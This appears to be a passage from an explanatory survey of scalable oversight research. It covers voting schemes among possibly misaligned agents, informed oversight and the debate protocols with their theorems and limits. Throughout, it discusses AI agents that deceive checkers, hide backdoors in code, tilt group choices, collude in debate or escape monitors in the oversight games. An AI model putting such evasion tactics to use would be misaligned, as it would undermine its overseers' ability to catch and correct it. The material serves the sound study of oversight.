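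Their proof limits how much a bad model can convey. With R rounds, the result is the same as if the safe models produced R candidate answers and the bad models could influence only which one the algorithm returned, if any. That choice conveys at most log₂(R+1) bits, or about 2.3 bits with four rounds. The limit applies to each answer separately, so bad models could still convey a long message over many answers. It also holds only if the models assumed to be safe are safe.

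Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a game for the same purpose in *Unexploitable search* (2025). They were concerned about tasks such as research advice, where an agent could give sound advice every time but systematically leave out whatever would reveal a flaw in an experiment. In the game, Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers as "evil", then Alice, the agent in training, gives an answer. If the rule doesn't flag her answer, Alice wins. If the rule flags it, Bob wins as long as he can produce an unflagged answer that scores about as well.

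Suppose all 100 answers in the example score equally well and Bob's rule flags just one. If Alice gives one answer 30% of the time, Bob can flag it and win 30% of the time. Alice does best by choosing evenly, which limits Bob to winning 1% of the time. She then cannot pursue a hidden aim, but she still gives the bad answer 1% of the time. The game can stop an agent from doing worse than a random choice, but getting below 1% requires someone who can recognise the bad answer.

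In general, the researchers guaranteed only that at least half of Alice's answers would be good, and even that assumed that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score. Sorting answers by resemblance is also riskiest under that assumption, because each bad answer can be mistaken for the good one near it.

One commenter doubted that the game could reduce bad answers from half to nearly none, and argued that Bob could use rules that flag good behaviour, which would reward Alice for sometimes behaving badly. One of the proposers replied that most high-scoring answers should be good, so choosing evenly among them should rarely produce a bad one. He added that the game should make it hard for Alice to pursue the same hidden aim across many tasks, but doubted that it could make even a single harmful answer unlikely when the harm was a back door in code.

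Simply rewarding varied answers doesn't work well either, because an agent can vary the names of its variables and leave the back door in every version. The researchers suggested limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming. The commenter preferred training the agent to stay close to what a careful human would do next. The proposer objected that this would need human demonstrations during training and would hold the agent back once it became more capable than the people it imitated.

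## Can agents catch an agent more capable than they are?

Christiano's vote also needs the three agents to have roughly equal abilities. His example was a process that produces a friendly human with probability 1−ε and a malicious superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, with probability ε. Some groups will contain two humans and a superintelligence. The humans have two of the three votes, but the superintelligence is likely to dominate the discussion, even when it is wrong. Christiano thought that any scheme for amplifying reliability would probably need agents with similar abilities.

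Copies of a single model should come close to meeting this condition. Mixing models to avoid shared mistakes makes it harder to meet, because models different enough to make different mistakes often differ in ability too. Even among equally capable agents, a bad one can have an advantage, because it can spend all its time on deception while the others divide theirs between finding a good action and checking proposals.

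### Tilting the choice between two good proposals

A more capable bad agent can do harm even if nobody accepts its proposal. With three agents, the chance that at least one is bad is about 3ε. Christiano hoped that the other two could stop the group from adopting a really bad answer, but the bad agent can still influence which of the other two agents' proposals wins.

Under his approval vote, if two aligned agents each approve both good proposals and reject the bad one, the good proposals tie. The bad agent can then break the tie by approving one of them.

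Suppose that each aligned agent's proposal has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that the bad agent can see but neither aligned agent can. A random pick between the two proposals would contain a mistake 5% of the time. The bad agent can pick a faulty proposal whenever there is one, which is 9.75% of the time. When ε is 1%, exactly one agent is bad in 2.94% of groups, so the bad agent's ability to choose the faulty proposal adds about 0.14 percentage points to the overall failure rate. That is nearly five times the 0.03 percentage points that come from groups with two or more bad agents.

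The harm from tilting also falls more slowly than the chance of two bad agents. Halving ε cuts that chance to a quarter but only halves the harm. So if the aligned agents have blind spots that a bad agent can see, failures cannot fall in proportion to ε², which was the best case Christiano hoped for.

Drawing one ballot at random limits the damage, because the bad agent's ballot then decides the outcome only a third of the time. In this example, this cuts the extra failures to a third, unless the bad agent can also persuade the others to vote for the faulty proposal. Drawing more proposals can make tilting worse, because a bad agent that can sway the group is more likely to have a faulty proposal to promote. With ten proposals that look good, the chance that at least one has a hidden mistake is 40%.

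Christiano pointed out that if the bad agent is no smarter than the others, they can counteract the tilt by choosing the better proposal. If it is much smarter, it can steer them towards failures too subtle for them to anticipate, and they can't make those failures less likely.

### Checking without knowing what the agent knew

A checker can fail even when it is more capable than the agent it is checking. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem, and his example was an AI system that is supposed to produce original art but may plagiarise instead. In Taylor's (2016) version, a system learns to write novels from a collection of human ones, and a person judges the results. The system is less intelligent than the person, but it can copy a novel and apply a simple rewriting rule so that a text search finds no match. The person would recognise the copy by comparing the two books, but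 doesn't know which book to look at.

Being cleverer doesn't let a checker reliably catch a copied novel, because copying a book takes much less work than finding the original. If the checker accepts 90% of original novels and 90% of copied ones, the likelihood ratio Λ (the first rate divided by the second) is 1, and repeating the check adds nothing. Suppose the checker also learns which books the AI system drew on, information the system already had. If the checker then accepts only 5% of the copies and still accepts 90% of the originals, Λ rises to 18.

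jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the condition more formally. An agent tries to maximise a score that an overseer gives it. The score works as an incentive if the agent can't predict its errors, because then the best way to get a high score is to do good work. But while choosing its action, the agent may have thoughts that never occur to the overseer, and these can tell it where the score will be too generous.

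In one of jessicat's examples, the agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku puzzle so that the puzzle can still be completed. The overseer can find solutions of its own, but most of them won't match the agent's entries, so it can't tell whether those entries are right. The agent can easily fix this by handing over its whole solution. An honest novelist has no equivalent, because no short document proves that a book isn't copied from another.

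Christiano's standard for informed oversight is that the overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good its action is. The overseer could try to do this by looking at the agent's thought processes, but jessicat notes that it would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works. Christiano suggested training a second agent to explain the first and having the two share some of their weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. The explainer might then have access to whatever the first agent has learned.

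Training adjusts an agent's weights over a huge amount of data, and the agent picks up patterns that help it act well. An overseer can study the same data, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that it would learn all the same patterns.

Another approach is to reward the agent for explaining itself. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers an agent that receives the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a bonus that grows with how informative its explanation is. This fails when an informative explanation would lower the evaluation by more than the bonus. Suppose a copied novel scores 8 if it passes as original and 2 if the system admits to copying, and an informative explanation earns 3. The system gets 8 for staying silent and 5 for admitting it, so it hides the copying. A bonus above 6 would make admitting it score higher, but then someone has to judge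 whether an explanation is complete, which is difficult for the same reason as judging the novel.

Theorists have also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a much weaker checker cannot tell some harmful outputs from harmless ones. In a vote among three agents, the aligned agents therefore need evidence that the bad agent doesn't control, beyond its proposal and its account of the proposal, because it can make up that account.

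### Arguments that persuade too well

A more capable agent could also exploit the discussion before the vote. Christiano considered an agent that judges human arguments well enough that hearing one usually makes its beliefs more accurate. A more powerful intelligence might find arguments that convince this agent whether or not they are sound, and in the extreme case it could convince the agent of almost anything.

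If a speaker can persuade a listener 95% of the time whether a claim is true or false, the listener's belief is no evidence of whether the claim is true, even if the listener feels certain. Christiano raised this problem as part of security amplification, the attempt to make bad inputs harder to find.

Christiano proposed that the agent defend itself by examining how it came to be persuaded. Suppose an agent concludes that a proposed software update is safe to install. It reviews a record of its own reasoning, such as "I concluded that the update is safe because it passed the tests and changes only one file", rather than rereading the argument. It then checks whether those steps should have convinced it, given who was making the argument. Under Christiano's test, an evaluation is faulty if someone who fully understood the process would not think it should have led to that belief.

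Christiano suggested two possible explanations for a record that looks fine but leads to a wrong conclusion. One of the steps may be wrong, perhaps because the claim that the update changes only one file was more convincing than it should have been. The agent can split that step into smaller ones and check them in the same way. Or each step may look fine, but the agent is wrong to think that together they justify the conclusion. It can then make a record of how it judged the first record, and examine that.

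An attacker might find an argument that gets through every round of checking. It would convince the agent, the record of that exchange would convince the agent too, and so would the record of each later check. Christiano called this a kind of fixed point. If such an argument exists, more rounds of checking can't make an attack harder than finding it.

Christiano wasn't sure how much to worry about this. A plainly wrong argument could conceivably survive every review, but he found it very hard to construct a plausible example, and an argument that does survive may well be convincing for good reasons. That is reassuring if the reviewer would eventually notice any mistake, but less so if the reviewer brings the same false belief to every record. He thought it more likely that agents would be unable to judge arguments in this abstract way at all, and would have to evaluate them directly instead.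 He considered this largely an empirical question, which researchers could test with people before powerful AI systems existed.

### When no part understands the whole

Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano's plan concern a different gap in ability, between a large system and the small agents that make it up. He argued that an agent's good intentions apply only to what it understands. If a thousand well-meaning agents each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their good intentions don't carry over to the result. Even if the agents are allowed to refuse steps, they can't tell which ones to refuse.

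Yudkowsky's example was a method for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. The agents work for at most a day and start out knowing only arithmetic, though they could learn algebra by evening. He did not see how a chain of such agents could invent the method, except by mechanically running a more intelligent program that they didn't understand. They then wouldn't be able to check what that program was using the method for.

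Christiano replied that his argument did not assume that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so he planned to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He agreed that aligned agents could end up running an optimiser with bad aims, and that his plan would fail if that were the only way to make the group more capable. The remaining disagreement was about how far agents can break difficult thinking into pieces that each of them understands. Christiano wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

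Yudkowsky's second objection is that it is much easier to check that a program does its task than to check that it does nothing else. A checker can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it, but it can't easily confirm that the program isn't also using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training against the easy check produces a program that solves the puzzle, along with any side effects the check can't detect.

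Christiano's answer was informed oversight by a smarter agent and a search for situations where the trained agent is likely to behave badly. He acknowledged that both were hard problems, and said he would largely give up hope for the plan if convinced that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. The smarter overseer would come from the previous round of amplification, so each round depends on the one before it.

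They also discussed a way to catch powerful agents without having to understand them. As Yudkowsky recalled it, developers would train a million diverse systems to predict what a person will write, hoping that at least one is honest. When the predictions differed, they would ask a real person and discard the systems that predicted badly. Yudkowsky worried about a dishonest system that shifts only a millionth of its probability from true messages to harmful ones. Each real answer would shift the odds against it by about one part in a million, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million answers, each requiring a day of somebody's thinking.

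Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, the developers would need only a small, fixed number of answers for each bad system. For other reasons, he had become pessimistic about using a large collection of systems, and he put more hope in verification and transparency. He said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. That is a problem for repeated voting, which took about 59 checks per decision in the earlier example, unless training can build the result into a faster agent.

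### What happens as the gap grows

*FormalJudge* (2026) describes tests in which four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 language model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, served as both agents and judges. For each agent size, the judges saw 200 deceptive and 200 honest records of the agent's work. The judges' accuracy fell substantially as the agents got larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. Having the judges reason step by step didn't consistently help, because the agents' false accounts were coherent.

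The paper's proposed method adds formal verification, in which software checks precisely stated conditions. With it, the smallest judge was far better at judging the largest agents than the best ordinary judge. Like the short program that blocks certain payments, this method helps only where someone can state such conditions.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how success at oversight depends on the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. They measured the general ability of 14 language models by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The models played four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, Houdini, from evading oversight. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another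 as Houdini, and the researchers fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden opponent among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
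| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

The estimated success generally falls as the gap grows. Debate does best, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. A single judge with that accuracy would have an advantage *g* of 0.017. By Hoeffding's bound, a majority vote would need about 12,000 such judges to guarantee an error below 0.1%, and their mistakes would have to be independent on every question.

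In the debate study, more capable debaters weren't harder to judge, perhaps because each had an equally capable opponent. That is encouraging, but the researchers assumed the debaters would really oppose each other, and noted that advanced agents might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

These percentages are extrapolations to a 400-point gap, and the strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest. The 10% forecast for hidden code is especially sensitive to this. Even the strongest Houdinis didn't clearly beat the weakest Guards more than half the time, and the forecast assumes that the Houdinis' steep line continues upwards. The more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they disguised their code better. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that these backdoors were often obvious to humans, and that a model prompted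 to deceive may not behave like a misaligned one.

Their model also allows for tasks where extra intelligence stops helping. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, so a competent child can draw against a superintelligent player. Restricting agents to tasks like this would remove a bad agent's advantage, but also most of the reason for using a capable agent.

### Overseeing in several steps

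If the capability gap is too large for one check, a developer can check in stages. A trusted Guard checks a slightly more capable system, which then becomes the Guard for the next one. Christiano's training loop has the same structure and uses amplification to produce each overseer. Every step has to succeed, because an undetected Houdini would check the systems after it.

In the simplest version of Engels and colleagues' model, both sides' ratings rise point for point with general ability. If Guards have a lead of *a* points over equally capable Houdinis and the total gap is Δ, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

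(1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *a*)/400))^(−*n*).

More steps make each check easier, but also add another chance to fail. The table shows the result for a gap of 800 points.

| How often a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (*a* = 800) | 50% | 82.6% | 88.3% |
| 76% (*a* = 200) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 50% (*a* = 0) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Intermediate steps help a great deal when Guards have a large advantage over equally able Houdinis. Engels and colleagues proved that if the two are evenly matched at equal ability, a single step is always best, though its chance of success may be tiny. On the fitted lines, the best number of steps grew with the ability gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. For hidden code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step was best beyond it, because the Houdinis' ratings eventually overtake the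 Guards'. The success rates in the table of games assume the best number of steps.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, which Engels and colleagues list as a limitation. A Guard and the system it has just approved may share blind spots, particularly if one helped to train the other. A developer may also have to repeat the whole process, and a chain that succeeds 88.3% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in six repetitions.

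Small steps are possible only if abilities grow gradually. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume this in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect no large jumps in general capability as long as developers increase computing power and research effort gradually, even if progress becomes very fast in calendar time. In case oversight fails, they also plan a second line of defence that treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

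## What do the theorems about debate guarantee, and what do they assume?

A vote among agents works only if most of them are aligned. Debaters don't have to care about the truth, as long as telling it is the best way to win, because whatever one wins, the other loses. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based the idea on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they thought only experiments could settle whether this holds in a particular setting.

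If it holds, an aligned agent who debates a saboteur about a proposal should win more often than not, which would give Christiano's vote its advantage. The theorems about debate are attractive because they cover every strategy the dishonest side could use, including its most convincing lies.

### Narrowing a claim to one step

In the 2018 protocol, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

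Irving and colleagues used the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii she loses, because she has admitted that Bali beats Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, without covering beaches or the weather, and ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Holding agents to their earlier claims also helped the honest player in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. It won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false answer in advance, and 74.4% when the liar didn't.

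Debate can reduce some claims to a final step that the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to 19. At least one count must then be wrong. Bob says which one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count | True count |
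|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49 to 56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49 to 52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 to 52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

After six rounds, Alice has to claim that 51 is prime. The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17, so Bob wins. The judge has only done some additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the primes up to 2⁸⁰, more numbers than anyone could check, would take 80 rounds. If Alice gives the true count from the start, Bob has no false half to point to.

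Irving and colleagues generalised this with the theory of computational complexity, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require. A judge working alone can settle questions that take a reasonable amount of time to answer, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If an agent supplies a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as whether a Sudoku can be solved. If two agents debate for enough rounds and both play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited.

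They presented this as an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve every such problem. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which turned out to hide a serious difficulty.

### The mistake that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since it was saved.

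They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. Suppose a false answer rests on 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know that the answer is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps.

Spot checks hardly help the judge tell the two cases apart. If she checks 20 random steps of the bad argument, she finds the mistake 2% of the time. Finding nothing wrong multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. She would have to check 500 steps to double the odds, and 990 to multiply them by 100.

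Barnes and Christiano described how to build such an argument. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with more subclaims. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains several false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones they are.

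Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime although nobody can find its factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows it isn't prime. The dishonest one claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. They didn't think this example would fool a judge, because the judge might be persuaded that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The honest ones were also long, reaching about 30 claims before half of the argument had been laid out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

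An expert can know something without being able to prove it to a layperson in small steps. The expert's reasons may depend on concepts learned from long experience. A step-by-step argument then looks quite different from the expert's own thinking, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they would find the mistake by searching.

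Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps fail. For example, if a 1,000-step argument needed at least 100 wrong steps to reach a false conclusion, a check of 20 random steps would miss all the errors at most about 12% of the time, and a check of 66 would miss them less than 0.1% of the time. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and warned that this might limit Christiano's amplification plan as well as debate.

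### Resampling a noisy judge

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make a debater write out the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, does this in steps that a person could each judge. The other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Bob can find the mistake by redoing Alice's work, which takes him about as long as it took her.

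However, human judgement is noisy, and two people may answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore modelled the judge as saying yes to each question with some fixed probability. Alice and Bob argue about a procedure of T steps, and the judge answers a question in some of them. Alice claims that the procedure ends in yes at least two thirds of the time, and Bob claims at most one third.

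Noise lets a dishonest debater cheat in a new way, which Irving and colleagues had noticed but not prevented. Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The new protocol prevents this by making the two debaters generate the randomness together, though Holland and colleagues later found a way to leak information in it. Each step works as follows.

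1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the procedure's record is 1, given the earlier bits.
2. Isolated copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two and drop any whole number from the sum. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the bit is 1. One honest random number is enough to make the sum random.
3. Bob either lets the step pass or stops the debate to dispute it.
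4. If Bob stops, the judge answers that one question many times, and Alice loses if her probability is too far from the observed share.

If Bob never stops, the last bit decides the verdict. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. Bob disputes the estimate, so raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

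How close is "close enough" depends on how much small errors can add up. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing every answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final yes by less than Kδ. For example, suppose a procedure asks ten questions and ends in yes only if all ten answers are yes. If each answer's chance of being yes falls from 100% to 99%, the chance of a final yes falls from 100% to 90.4%, so K is about 10. K is much smaller for a procedure whose result barely depends on any one answer. In general, K can be as large as the number of steps.

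Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up. Alice's stated probability must be within 1/(4*d*) of the share that the judge's answers show, and the judge answers the disputed question

192 *d*² ln 100

times. With these settings, any error that an honest Bob lets through is almost certainly smaller than 1/*d*. All such errors together then move the result by less than K/*d*, which is at most 1/150.

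If Alice's claim is true, she can win at least 60% of the time against any opponent, and if it is false, an honest Bob can hold her to at most 40%. These limits apply even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, while the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the procedure. This partly answers Christiano's worry about a much more capable bad agent. Most of the allowed 40% error comes from the procedure itself, which may give the wrong answer up to a third of the time even when everyone is honest. In the proof, debate lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 66.7% to about 63%, which the theorem rounds down to 60%.

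These rates are the same as the weak checker's in the earlier example, so repeating the debate and counting the results reduces errors exactly as repeating the checks did, with about 60 debates for a good proposal. Unlike the checker's rates, these hold whatever the losing side tries.

The number of judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, as long as K stays the same, but it is very large. With K = 1, the judge answers the disputed question about 20 million times, and Alice's tolerance is a sixth of a percentage point. With K = 10, the judge answers about two billion times. A sharper inequality of the kind Hoeffding proved would cut these numbers to a sixth, which is still more than three million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the main theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers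 to trust it where the two differ.

In practice, nobody will ask people the same question millions of times, so developers usually train a model to predict human judgements from a limited number of examples and query it as often as needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that such a model is likely to be a flawed judge.

Repetition can't remove errors that most judgements share. Suppose a study has a subtle flaw that 70% of raters miss. An honest Alice reports that 30% of raters would find it, and 20 million answers confirm the 30%. The procedure then usually keeps the study, and repeating the whole debate makes that result more certain. The debate has worked perfectly by the protocol's definition, because the theorem defines the correct answer as the judge's usual answer. Resampling removes random differences between judgements, but the judge still has the same error floor as a committee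 of similar agents. One problem the paper left open is whether debate can cope with a judge who answers some of the questions wrongly.

### Paying for probabilities

Writing out the whole argument can also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach a conclusion in a fairly short computation, while an argument for it that people can judge has far too many steps for the system to write out. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, as in the example with prime numbers, so obfuscation becomes possible again.

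In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her reasons into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false subclaim and only assigns a probability to each one. Alice chooses which subclaim to examine next and bets on whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. She then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the claim is small enough for the judge to check.

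The payments work like a series of bets:

- At the start, Bob gives a probability for each answer to the original question. A random draw uses those probabilities, and Alice earns a small prize if it lands on her answer.
- In each later round, a random draw uses Bob's probabilities to decide which subclaims count as true. If they support the claim above them, the result is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Alice earns the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she bet in the right direction, and pays it if she didn't.
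- In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The stakes rise from round to round by a factor ρ, which the designers choose in advance.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find the mistake. She splits the argument in half ten times. Under the older rules, Bob had to say each time which half contained the mistake, and he would guess right all ten times only once in 1,024 attempts. Under the new rules, he can give consistent probabilities that each part is sound: 0% for the whole argument, 50% for each half, 75% for each quarter, and so on up to 1,023 in 1,024 for a single step. The step the judge finally checks will be sound 1,023 times out of 1,024, as Bob estimated, so Alice's bets earn nothing on average, and she doesn't win the opening prize.

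This works even if Bob doesn't know the truth, as long as Alice can't profit by betting against his probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always find such probabilities by consulting Alice's strategy many times and correcting the errors she would exploit. He needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so each split can have only a few subclaims.

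### Why stability matters for usefulness but not for safety

An honest Alice has the opposite problem. Suppose all 1,024 steps are right, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. His figures are still consistent with one another, so she can show that he is wrong only in the last round. There the judge finds the step sound, and she earns 1 minus 1,023/1,024, or about 0.001.

Whether that is enough depends on the argument's stability. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion needs all *q* subclaims to be true, ρ is *q*. If it needs any two of three subclaims and all three are true, ρ is 1.5.

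The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A single chain of 1,000 necessary steps, split all at once, has a ρ of 1,000.

Stability lets an honest Alice recover what she loses to a dishonest Bob. If Bob understates a true conclusion by some amount, stability means he must also understate at least one subclaim by at least 1/ρ of that amount. The stakes in the next round are ρ times as high, so Alice can win back her loss by betting on that subclaim. If Bob keeps understating subclaims, she follows the error down to the judge, where he can't shift it any further. Over *d* levels, the theorem guarantees her a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

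In the chain of 1,024 steps, each split has two necessary halves, so ρ is 2 and the guarantee is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, which her 0.001 exceeds. But if the designers had expected more robust arguments and set ρ to 1.5, the guarantee would be about 0.012. Her 0.001 would then make her look almost like a liar, and the protocol would reject a correct answer.

An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice. The proof that Bob can limit her payoff doesn't assume that her argument is stable or that anyone can answer her subclaims. If she answers a share *s* of the questions correctly, her average payoff is at most *s*/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error that Bob can shrink by working harder. So if an argument is unstable, the protocol errs by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones, which suits Christiano's purposes.

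However, Bob can tell honest payoffs from dishonest ones only if his error is small compared with 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and the bound on his work grows with the inverse square of that error. For the chain of 1,024 steps, this means a factor of 2,048², about four million, which is far more work than reading all 1,024 steps. The method saves effort only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split, so it suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence and offers little for a long proof in which every line is necessary.

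Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared debate to code review. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often still say which parts of a program look risky and ask for tests. A programmer who supplies enough tests can show that the program probably works, even if the reviewer doubts each test on its own.

The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given what is known about the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim separately. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. Others have had little time to check the new proof. The noisy-judge theorem has a machine-checked proof, but the paper doesn't report one for this theorem.

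### How little the judge has to read

If the judge never makes a mistake, debate requires the judge to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. In its main method, cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs.

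For a computation with *s* operations, this takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits. A computation with about a million operations needs 23 bits, and 20 of them only specify where to look. One with a billion operations needs 33 bits.

The number can't fall much further. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, at most 2^ℓ different bits can affect the decision. So if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that every problem a debate can efficiently settle needs only a constant multiple of log₂ *n* bits, and that letting the judge make random choices doesn't lower this for the hardest of these problems.

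However, bits don't measure human effort, since a person may take a second or a week to answer one question. The result also assumes that the judge is always right. Because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, it doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments. The judge's workload is 23 bits if the judge is perfect, but about 20 million judgements of a single step if the judge is noisy, even when K is only 1. The length of the argument therefore affects the judge's workload much less than noise does.

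Competition between debaters may not always be necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued in 2023 that it was, because well-known theorems about checking a single untrusted agent do not hold when the computation consults something like human judgement, which the checker can question but not inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-agent checks to some computations of this kind, which removes the risk of debaters colluding.

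### From theorems to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need for an AI system trained through debate. A forum post of the same title lists three of its claims. The first is that when training has come close to the game's equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. The second is that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above that fraction. The third is that a system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues didn't think a strong argument was possible yet.

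An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. Theorems can show that honesty wins at equilibrium, but not that training will get there. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that would guarantee that training reaches equilibrium, and they described a cycle that could prevent it. In that cycle, both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws. With no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

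The prover-estimator theorem covers training that only comes close to equilibrium, and guarantees that Alice is right on at least 95% of questions if the gap is small enough. For the chain of 1,024 steps, the gap has to be below about five millionths of the largest stake, because honest play earns so little. More robust arguments allow a wider gap. Developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked, because the payoff falls below a known threshold when she can't make stable arguments that she knows to be true. But measuring such small payoffs when bets can be as large as 1 would take a very large number of debates.

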